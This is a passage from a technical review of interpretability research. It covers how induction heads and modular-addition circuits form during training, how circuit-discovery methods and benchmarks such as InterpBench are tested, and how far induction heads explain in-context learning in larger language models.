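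Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tested the method further by tracking susceptibilities during training. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which make it a point in 16-dimensional space. The researchers plotted these points in fewer dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and compared plots from different times in training.

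The cloud of points was long and thin at first. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, roughly stage LM4, it thickened as repeated sequences separated from word endings. For repeated sequences, the share of variance along the second component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This agrees with earlier evidence about when induction heads formed, but the method detected the change in a model whose stages had known timing.

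The study also shows that the neat split depends on how researchers arrange the data. When they analysed both layers together, the second component was broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second. The induction circuit's heads still stood out within each layer, but their signs no longer separated them from the other heads.

A second feature of the drawings may be more informative because nobody had expected it. A group of space and line-break tokens split off from the main cloud and later rejoined it, forming what the researchers call the spacing fin. Tokens farther out in the fin have more blank tokens before them, so the model probably counts these blanks in some way. The researchers do not yet know how, and they warn that the fin may depend on their vocabulary, which has many separate tokens for spaces. UMAP can also distort distances. Finding the heads responsible and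 confirming their role by ablation would be a stronger success for the method than finding induction again.

The induction results so far all come from one small architecture trained on one text dataset. The additional training runs show that the results do not depend on a particular starting point, but they do not show whether the results hold for models with MLP layers or many more heads.

Some evidence comes from another task. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. Both heads first copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the range between them, and the LLC fell at the same time, even without weight decay. Researchers can see this division directly in the weights, which makes the case easier to check than a language model. However, another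 researcher had already described the division, so this too is a test on a known result.

### The learning coefficient during grokking

Singular learning theory makes a prediction that seems to fit modular addition well. Suppose that two sets of weights fit n training examples. In Bayesian learning, the preferred set is the one for which

n × loss + λ log n

is lower. Where both losses are nearly zero, the second term decides, and the solution with the lower LLC wins. If the coefficients differ by 1 and n is 1,000, the theory favours the simpler solution by a factor of about 1,000. A network that groks could therefore be moving from a complex solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises.

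*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs, as in Gromov's construction. The researchers trained 100 networks with 1,024 neurons each to add modulo 53. The LLC, estimated only from the training pairs, rose to a peak, then declined while accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed. The researchers note that Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had reported similar results in a 2023 hackathon project on modular addition.

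The experiment supports the prediction better than the paper's formulas do. If p is the modulus and K is the number of neurons, the formulas give the memorising solution an LLC of at most ½pK and the generalising solution an LLC of ½K(3p−1). For the values of p and K used in the experiment, these come to 27,136 and 80,896. The generalising solution would then be about three times as complex as the memorising one, but the theory requires it to be less complex.

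The two formulas are not really comparable, because the first treats the first layer as frozen while the second allows every weight to vary. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer effective neurons than it has, which would lower the second figure. That figure would fall below the first only if the network used fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 neurons. However, in their measurements the final LLC keeps growing in proportion to the number of neurons, even though all the networks generalise. They interpret this as a sign that a wide network is not simply a narrow one with spare neurons.

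They also compared the LLC with the trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure of how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. The two moved together until the end of grokking, after which the LLC continued to fall while the trace rose. The LLC therefore added little information to the trace during the transition.

The theory also concerns which solution Bayesian learning prefers as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking the examples stay the same and only the training time increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not claim to predict when the change will happen. Whether their account extends to grokking in general is a separate question.

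The decline of the LLC would fit the clean-up phase, in which the network discards its memorised answers. Researchers could test this by plotting the LLC alongside the restricted and excluded losses for the same network. If the LLC peaked when the excluded loss levelled off, that would be good reason to connect its decline with the clean-up. The published curve compares the LLC only with loss, accuracy and curvature, so it shows when the network changed but not which circuit was forming.

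### Clamping activations throughout training

A curve that bends when a circuit forms shows only a correlation. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) instead intervened by fixing chosen activations throughout training and watching what the rest of the network could learn. They call this clamping and took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of selected neurons.

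Their two-layer transformer, which has no MLP layers, receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and must output that character's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise them. For a while it guessed between the two labels in its input and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

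Many second-layer heads became induction heads, and head 3 was the strongest. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. Keeping only head 3 gave about 98% accuracy, and removing only head 3 gave about the same. The other heads can therefore jointly replace it, so ablating one head at a time would badly underestimate what most of them can do. ACDC has difficulty with OR gates for the same reason.

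The researchers then trained the network again with only one second-layer head switched on from the beginning, repeating this for each head in turn. Every head learned the task, though later than the full network did. This suggests that the extra heads speed up learning but are not necessary for it. Examining the finished network could not have established this, because removing heads after training does not show what the network would have learned without them.

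By clamping parts of the circuit, Singh and colleagues identified three smaller circuits that develop smoothly but whose interaction may produce the sudden drop in loss. If the circuit's effect were the product of three parts, for example, gradual improvement in each could look like a single jump. The product would be 0.1% of its maximum when each part is at 10% of its full strength, 12.5% when each is at 50%, and 73% when each is at 90%.

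One of the three circuits copies the chosen label to the output. Earlier work concentrated on how the head finds the right position and often assumed that copying was easy. The result adds copying to the standard account of induction as another thing that has to develop before the circuit works.

### Induction in three quantities

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified a similar task enough to prove how training proceeds. The input is N items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model is a simplified transformer with two attention layers, and it stores each layer's output next to the earlier information instead of adding the two together.

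If each item is a list of D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. The researchers proved that training changes these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, each training step uses the average over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction.

The result depends mostly on that last assumption. Rotating all the items leaves the data statistically the same, so it must also leave the average training step the same. Very few matrices are unaffected by every such rotation, so each block of the weights can only be zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity and one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's. Together, the blocks have 19 multipliers. Some of the same researchers proved a related result for a class of artificial tasks in 2026, in their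 work on elementary attention operations.

In experiments with ordinary random data, only three of the 19 quantities grew large, and together they form an induction circuit:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ copies the label found in this way to the output.

When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the model learned at least as quickly, so the other 16 are not needed even as temporary support during training.

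With some further assumptions, they also proved the order in which the three appear. γ appears first, because even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which contains a little of the right label, so copying it already reduces the loss slightly. β appears next, because it can use the faint trace of the preceding item that each label picks up by chance. Once both are in place, α gets a strong training signal and grows quickly. The time until all three are present grows with the square of N, so a context with twice as many pairs takes about four times as long to learn.

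This order is almost the reverse of what Hoogland and colleagues observed in their language model, where the previous-token heads, which correspond to α, formed before the induction heads. The difference probably comes from the data. In ordinary text, knowing the previous token helps to predict common phrases, so learning it improves predictions even before induction heads form. In the task studied by Muşat and colleagues, that information is useless until the other two parts can use it. A method could therefore correctly report either order, depending on the network.

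The simplified model is less realistic than a language model, but it has a proved sequence of events, which none of the LLC studies of induction had. Researchers could estimate the LLC while α, β and γ grow, then ask someone who doesn't know when each one appeared to locate the three events on the curve. If that person placed them correctly, the result would be much better evidence for the method than another match with stages LM3 and LM4.

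## From small known circuits to larger models and purpose-built benchmarks

Nearly all the tests so far used networks with one or two layers, trained on a single task or a modest amount of text. Researchers want methods that work on models thousands of times larger, so it matters whether a method that does well on induction or modular addition also does well elsewhere.

### What a toy test can rule out

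The main objection to these tests is that they favor methods suited to toy networks. A researcher who keeps adjusting a method until it recovers a known circuit may be tuning it to the peculiarities of one small network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about networks with constructed weights, arguing that nobody can tune a circuit-finding method on networks so unlike trained ones. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) objects to toy tasks more broadly, including modular arithmetic. Networks trained on such tasks do not process natural language, so it is unclear whether findings about them transfer to models that do.

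The usual reply is that a toy test can reject a method quickly. If a method can't recover a known mechanism in a network that runs in milliseconds, there is little reason to spend weeks applying it to a large model. Conmy and colleagues used only two heads and an OR gate to show that ACDC discards one of two interchangeable parts. The same problem can also arise in trained networks, since Singh and colleagues trained one whose induction heads could replace one another.

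A method's failure on a toy model justifies rejecting the method only if the toy model resembles the larger model in whatever respect caused the failure. ACDC reveals very little about modular addition, but this does not show that it cannot find circuits among the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2

Papers on circuit discovery now usually score methods on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the salt. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which attention heads in GPT-2 Small perform this task. The model was trained on ordinary text, which partly answers the objection about natural language, although the test sentences follow a few templates. But the reference circuit used to score methods is only what researchers inferred.

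Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call it a ground-truth circuit in *S3martCirc*. They score their method partly by how many of the published components it recovers, and only one of the older methods they tested does about as well. They also measure how far accuracy falls when they remove each method's circuit from the model. Removing the circuit their own method found lowers accuracy on IOI by 96%.

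A second 2026 paper shows why recovery of the published heads should be scored separately from performance. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software library called CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* and test six discovery methods on the same task. They measure faithfulness in two ways, by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted text (patching) and by setting them to zero (ablation). A score of 1 on either measure means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour.

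| Method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads recovered, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP with an adaptive path (EAP-GP) | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| IBCircuit, which learns what to keep | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| CD-T, which tracks relevant signals forward | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

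The method that recovers the most published heads has the second-lowest ablation score, and CD-T has the highest although it recovers none.

CD-T may not have found a rival mechanism. Its 15 top-ranked components include all 12 of the model's MLP layers, while the published list contains only attention heads. A circuit that contains every MLP layer isn't a very specific explanation. The overlap also seems to cover only the top 15 components. In a sample run of EAP-IG on this task, the library returned a circuit of 46 components, so the high-scoring CD-T circuit may have included published heads ranked below the top 15.

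The two papers also give very different impressions of integrated gradients. In CircuitKIT's test, EAP-IG fully recovers the model's behaviour under patching. When Zheng and colleagues removed the circuit that a version of the method had found, accuracy fell by only 0.17%. Seth and colleagues test whether the circuit is sufficient, and Zheng and colleagues test whether the model can manage without it. GPT-2's published circuit includes backup heads, so a circuit can pass the first test and fail the second. (Zheng and colleagues also let the method choose individual MLP neurons, which makes the circuits themselves different.)

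They also ran their method on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They had no published circuits to compare with for these models, so they could report only accuracy, logits and circuit size. On IOI in the Llama model, removing the circuit lowered accuracy by 69% on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 42.

### Known circuits in artificial models

Researchers can be more certain of a model's mechanism if they build it themselves. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles programs written in a language called RASP into transformer weights, so that particular heads and MLP layers carry out each step. This provides the strongest kind of known answer, because the mechanism is built in. Conmy and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both used compiled programs of this kind.

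Tracr models are less realistic than trained networks. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and that the model never stores several features in overlapping directions, though trained networks often do. A method could therefore succeed on a Tracr model just by looking for the few nonzero components.

InterpBench is their attempt to keep the known circuit and lose the strange weights. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For each program, the researchers decide which head or MLP layer of a new transformer should carry out each step, then train the transformer to comply:

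1. Pick two inputs. Run the program on the first, but give one of its steps the value it would have on the second.
2. Make the same swap in the transformer, at the component assigned to that step, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
3. Make a swap at a component to which no step is assigned, and penalise any change from the correct answer.
4. Run the transformer without swaps, and penalise wrong answers.

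Suppose a program counts the commas in a text and reports whether there are more than three, and head 2 is assigned to do the counting. If the first text has one comma and the second has five, swapping head 2's output should change the answer from no to yes. Swapping the output of head 3, which is not part of the circuit, should change nothing. Without the third training step, head 3 could do some of the counting, and the intended circuit would be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found that an earlier version of the training, which lacked this step, produced models where components outside the circuit affected the output.

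The researchers trained the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. This grade of known answer falls between built in and inferred, because researchers choose where each step happens but training determines how the weights carry it out. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training, and an unassigned head may affect the output on other inputs.

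To test realism, Gupta and colleagues compared InterpBench models with Tracr models and with transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. When they removed the components that ACDC rejected, the accuracy of InterpBench models followed that of the ordinary transformers more closely than that of Tracr models did. InterpBench models are therefore better stand-ins for small trained transformers, but not necessarily for language models. Each model performs a single task, and the researchers left out tests of sparse autoencoders because such models have too few features to show superposition (the storage of many features in overlapping directions).

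Even when researchers train a known circuit into a model, they have to decide how to represent it. Later researchers had to expand one of these circuits from 30 listed edges to 587 to run it as a set of edges without losing any of its computation. A method that returned only the original 30 would be correct under the first representation but would miss most of the edges in the second.

In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues published MIB, a benchmark with fixed tasks that make the results of interpretability methods comparable between papers. It tests whether a method can find the circuit for a task and whether it can find where a model represents a given variable of the computation. Fixed tasks do not supply a known mechanism, so for an ordinary pretrained model, the most realistic kind of test, a benchmark still has to rely on a reference circuit or a faithfulness score.

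### A language model with known neurons

Korznikov and colleagues address the problem of realism differently, by training a five-layer Sparse Transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active at any position. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. SAEs try to find this kind of decomposition, so researchers can compare an SAE's directions with the known vectors.

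The researchers call this "operational ground truth". The vectors and the active neurons are known for certain, but what each neuron represents is inferred. The inference is supported by a test in which a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to predict where it fires. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss.

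The design also doesn't supply a known circuit. Korznikov and colleagues had to search for circuits by ablation, as one would in any other model. For 14 of 15 test sentences, they found a set of at most 50 neurons that kept 95% of the probability of the right word. Those circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they don't describe how attention moves information between positions, and a method for finding induction heads would have no known answer to be checked against.

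The test is useful, however, for methods that look for units. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, gave each the correct number of latents, and compared every real output vector with the closest learned one. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

The SAE's result is worrying because the layer's output fits the assumptions behind SAEs exactly. The transcoder has the advantage of predicting the output from the input, much as the MLP layer itself does, but it remained ahead when the researchers changed how many latents could be active and how the method chose them. Olah's toy model had shown that a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original model does not have when its training data repeat an input. That is a reason to be cautious with transcoders, but not to prefer SAEs,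 which do worse here.

The model still differs from ordinary language models in the property being tested, because its neurons are sparse by design, while a typical model's neurons respond to many unrelated things. It is also small, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

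Most of these benchmarks use faithfulness scores to guide the search for a circuit or to judge its result. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether these scores can be used to identify the better of two circuits when both are already available.

They compare pairs of circuits of equal size. Each circuit's faithfulness is the negative KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, measured on 100 prompts. A second measure, Q, is the percentage of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For the task about later years, Q is instead the percentage of answers that name a later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower faithfulness.

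The researchers first made circuits by exchanging some components of a reference circuit for others, so no search method was involved. With ordinary resampling outside the circuit, faithfulness misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. They then took the outputs of four search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. One of the four, Edge-SP, applies Subnetwork Probing to individual edges. Under the same resampling, the score misranked:

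| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The rates are high enough to matter when someone uses the score to choose between similar circuits, but most of the losses are small. Each test prompt has three sets of replacement activations, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals may be due to the choice of prompts.

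Q is also measured under resampling, so both measures in the table above replace activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. They can still rank circuits differently. Suppose the full model gives the right name a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a divergence of only 0.02 but picks the wrong name. A circuit that gives them 90% and 10% picks the right name but has a divergence of 0.31. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness and the second on Q, and it isn't obvious which has better recovered the mechanism.

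The misranking rates are often much higher when zeros replace the missing parts, reaching 53.4% of pairs of edited circuits on the later-years task, with an average loss of 25.5 points. The score here is based on zeros while the criterion is based on resampling, so the comparison mainly confirms that the choice of replacement can reverse a ranking.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components kept in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals makes the components compute under unusual conditions. A circuit may score well because it still works with the replacements rather than because it contains the right mechanism. Redwood had encountered a similar problem when it gave some layer-0 heads attention patterns from another text.

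To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the wrong preference held on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals at some places outside the circuits and scored both circuits again. They tried up to 50 random selections of places for each pair, and counted the pair as a success only if a single selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the eligible places was enough.

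This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong rankings. The size of their contribution is less clear, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close comparison. It would help to know how often the same restorations turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score, since the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute.

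### Which methods kept their ranking

The same experiments allow a direct test of the toy-selection objection, because the four search methods ran on both InterpBench and pretrained models. The first column below shows the average Q over ten InterpBench tasks.

| Circuit from | InterpBench | Indirect objects | Later years | Docstrings | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 86.7% | 90.5% | 95.8% | 27.9% | 84.3% |
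| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 34.5% | 83.0% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% | 36.0% | 85.5% |
| Edge-SP | 98.2% | 85.6% | 99.8% | 37.2% | 33.1% |
| Reference | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 34.0% | 87.7% |

EAP-IG does best on InterpBench's artificial models and remains at or near the top on most of the others. Edge-SP comes second on InterpBench, but its average there did not predict how uneven its other results would be. It does best on later years and docstrings, but is far behind on acronyms and is the worst method on indirect objects.

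EAP's low average in the results above comes from two tasks, on which it scores 59.1% and 25.8%. It scores at least 95% on the other eight. Gupta and colleagues had also found that EAP performed poorly on InterpBench, although Syed and colleagues had found it better overall than ACDC at matching published circuits in language models. Rejecting EAP because of the two low scores would mean losing a fast method that does reasonably well on GPT-2. The failures are still useful if they lead researchers to look for what the two tasks have in common.

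ACDC's results depend more on the test than on the size of the model. Its circuits agree with GPT-2's answers on 94.7% of IOI prompts here, but ACDC scored only 0.208 and 0.039 on the same task in CircuitKIT's comparison. Seth and colleagues attribute those scores to forcing ACDC's edges into a circuit with a fixed number of nodes.

The faithfulness score seems less reliable on pretrained models than on InterpBench. Among EAP-IG circuits, it misranked 24.4% of pairs on the pretrained models but only 2.5% on InterpBench. Much of this difference may come from ties. The EAP-IG circuits average 100.00% on seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, so one circuit is hardly ever better than another on those tasks. A score can look reliable on such easy tasks because there are few pairs it could misrank.

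The bottom row of the table also shows why a published circuit may be an unreliable reference. The published docstring circuit reproduces the model's answer only 34% of the time under resampling, and three of the four methods found circuits of the same size that do slightly better. Scoring them by overlap with the reference would penalise this improvement. On InterpBench, EAP-IG's circuits match or beat the trained-in circuit on all ten tasks. These circuits may not be better mechanisms, because many edges in the converted references do nothing and a search can include other edges in their place. Even so, a high Q does not show that a method has found the known mechanism.

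No such comparison exists for most other methods. Bushnaq and colleagues had no reference circuit to check against when they extended parameter decomposition to a language model. Learning coefficients have tracked induction only in small models, and compact proofs are still limited to very small networks.

### Induction heads in models of about a billion parameters

Researchers can also use induction heads to compare models of different scales, since they can look for the same attention pattern in any transformer. Xu did this in models of several sizes. His ablation results are weak for the largest models, which have about a billion active parameters, but the study shows which steps of his method still work at that size.

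The attention pattern carried over to larger models, but his label-free ranking of heads by how much their outputs vary carried over less well. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing the six top-ranked heads lowered accuracy on induction from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%, so removing the selected heads reduced accuracy by nearly three times as much (the paper reports about four times). Three of the six were induction heads, and the other three were previous-token heads with little individual effect. In the billion-parameter models, general-purpose heads from the first two layers fill the top of the ranking instead, and only searching for the induction pattern finds the relevant heads.

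The heads' location does not carry over even between training runs of the same model. Xu trained his smallest model six times, and the important heads for a related retrieval task were in the first layer in one run and in the last few layers in others. In the 124-million-parameter model, however, the same five induction heads stayed in place when training continued on a different collection of web text.

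Venkatesh (2026, *Architecture, Not Scale*) counts how many heads one must remove to do 80% of the possible damage to induction, using random token sequences that contain a pair A, B and end with a second A.

| Model | Heads removed for 80% damage |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | more than 20 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 22 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 28 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6 |
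| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6 |

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses it and Pythia does not. If this is right, size alone does not make a circuit harder to find. But Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer. The unit of counting may also explain part of the result, because seven heads share each set of values in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so disabling one set affects all seven.

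A large effect from ablation also doesn't prove that a head belongs to the circuit for a particular task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, disabling a single head in the first layer wrecks performance on indirect objects and on recalling facts. Two such different tasks may both fail because the ablation damages something that all later layers need. Venkatesh removed random heads from the middle of the model as a control on indirect objects, but this does not rule out that explanation. Removing other heads from the first layer would be a better check.

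Both papers are single-author preprints, and they disagree about whether the 160-million-parameter Pythia model has a working induction circuit. Xu includes it among the models that do, while Venkatesh finds no such circuit. The model's loss on Venkatesh's sequences is much higher than random guessing would give, which may reflect a problem with the sequences rather than a lack of induction heads. The papers also differ on how many heads matter in larger Pythia models. Xu reports three to six for the 1-billion-parameter version, and Venkatesh reports 22 for the 1.4-billion-parameter version. Xu measures how often the model's top prediction is right, which is already low before any ablation and can quickly fall to zero. Venkatesh measures loss, which can keep rising as more heads are ablated. Running both measures on the same model and sequences would show how much of the disagreement is about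 the heads.

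## What the two circuits explained beyond the small models

Induction heads exist in models with billions of parameters, but finding them there does not show what they contribute. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights, as when it learns a task from a few examples. Researchers also hoped that the Fourier circuit from modular addition would explain grokking in general, and perhaps how language models add ordinary numbers. Later experiments support a narrower version of each idea.

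### The claim about in-context learning

Models do much more with a prompt than repeat parts of it, so the claim depends on a looser kind of induction. A head could match the current token to something similar earlier in the prompt, rather than to an exact copy, and then make something similar to what came next more likely. Olsson and colleagues found examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that repeats random tokens also matches English, French and German versions of the same text, attending to the word that should come next. Another identifies which of four templates a line follows and puts about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions.

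To measure in-context learning, they took a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and subtracted its loss on the 500th. This token-loss difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. The researchers studied 34 models and graded each line of evidence by model size. For the claim that induction heads supply most in-context learning, their grades were:

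| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the ability appear together | medium | medium | medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | medium | medium | weak |
| Removing the heads reduces the ability | strong | medium | not tested |
| Some heads also do abstract matching | – | – | plausible |
| The known mechanism should produce the ability | weak | – | – |
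| Small and large models behave alike | – | – | by analogy |

The architecture test was the most inventive. To let even one-layer models match on the preceding token, Olsson and colleagues blended each key with the one before it:

new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The prediction could easily have failed, so this is good evidence that the ability to match on the preceding token drives the early jump. It says less about what large models do by the end of training.

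When the researchers removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference disappeared. They did not have such ablations for their large models, and they described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

Olsson and colleagues also found that removing most other heads increased the measure, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. They knew that many researchers used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, or learning a task from examples in the prompt, but chose the token-loss difference because it was more general. Much of the later disagreement comes from their choice of measure.

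### Heads that copy and heads that carry the task

A model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. In 2024 Eric Todd and colleagues traced this ability to heads whose outputs encode the task, here naming a capital. They called this encoding a function vector. Adding it to the model's computation on another prompt can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

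In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction by each head's attention on repeated random tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

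The top 2% of heads on one score included none of the top 2% on the other in seven models, and the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top heads on one score were around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes heads that encode the task.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations of each type while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect on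 the token-loss difference than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as the models grew.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures a causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, but a head that helps with one few-shot task may well help with another. The finding that induction heads did no better than random heads is more informative, because this imbalance cannot explain it. However, it covers only induction heads without high function-vector scores, because the researchers excluded the others.

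Induction might still matter during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

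### Changing how much a model learns to copy

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the stepping-stone idea by reducing the incentive to copy during training. Its method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that a model could predict by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the text. For example, if "ley" has already followed "Durs", the model gains nothing from predicting "ley" after the next "Durs". It excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

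They trained two models with a billion parameters, one normally and one with HAPAX. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of copying came from which tokens they excluded. The table shows how many strong induction heads each of the two main models formed at any point in training, and how accurate the fully trained models were on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying:

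| | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 80%, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example shares the target answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The last row matters because some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. On the three sentence-level tasks, the normal model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the researchers removed those examples, which suggests that it had mostly been copying.

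HAPAX did not eliminate induction. By the end of training, accuracy on random repetition was 66% lower than in the normal model, so a weak form of induction may have been enough to help other heads develop. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses one run of each model, though two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Still, few-shot learning appeared at about the same time in both models, even though induction heads did not form suddenly in the HAPAX model. The token-loss difference got worse during HAPAX training while few-shot learning developed, which is strong evidence that this measure mostly tracks copying.

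Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short sequences of random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. In the main experiments, such a snippet initially preceded half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

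Even so, removing the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced few-shot performance more than removing random heads did. The relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz also cite Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, who found that removing a small share of induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt would attribute at least part of these effects to heads that do both jobs.

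The importance of induction heads also depends on how researchers build the model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 36-layer model of three billion parameters with two alternatives. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, and the other applied some of its layers twice. Removing highly ranked induction heads hurt both few-shot performance and predictions late in a text more in the two alternatives than in the ordinary model. Duplicating layers also duplicates their heads, and most of the strong induction heads in the grown model descended from heads that had formed early in training. Function-vector heads also remained important in these models.

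Attention heads may not be the most important part of the copying mechanism in every model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models, and each had a head with an induction score of at least 0.869, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model had the highest score, 0.978, although Venkatesh had found no working induction circuit in it. But in the 70-million-parameter version, removing the top induction head reduced a measure of copying by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer beside it reduced the measure by 2.16. An MLP layer is much larger than one head, so the comparison shows only that the head depends on other parts of the model, not that the MLP layer does the copying.

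The 2022 claim still holds in part. Induction heads copy repeated sequences, which helps models of many sizes predict later tokens. They can also contribute to few-shot learning, especially in small models or when the same heads also represent the task. The evidence no longer supports the claim that they account for most few-shot learning in larger models.

### Why networks grok

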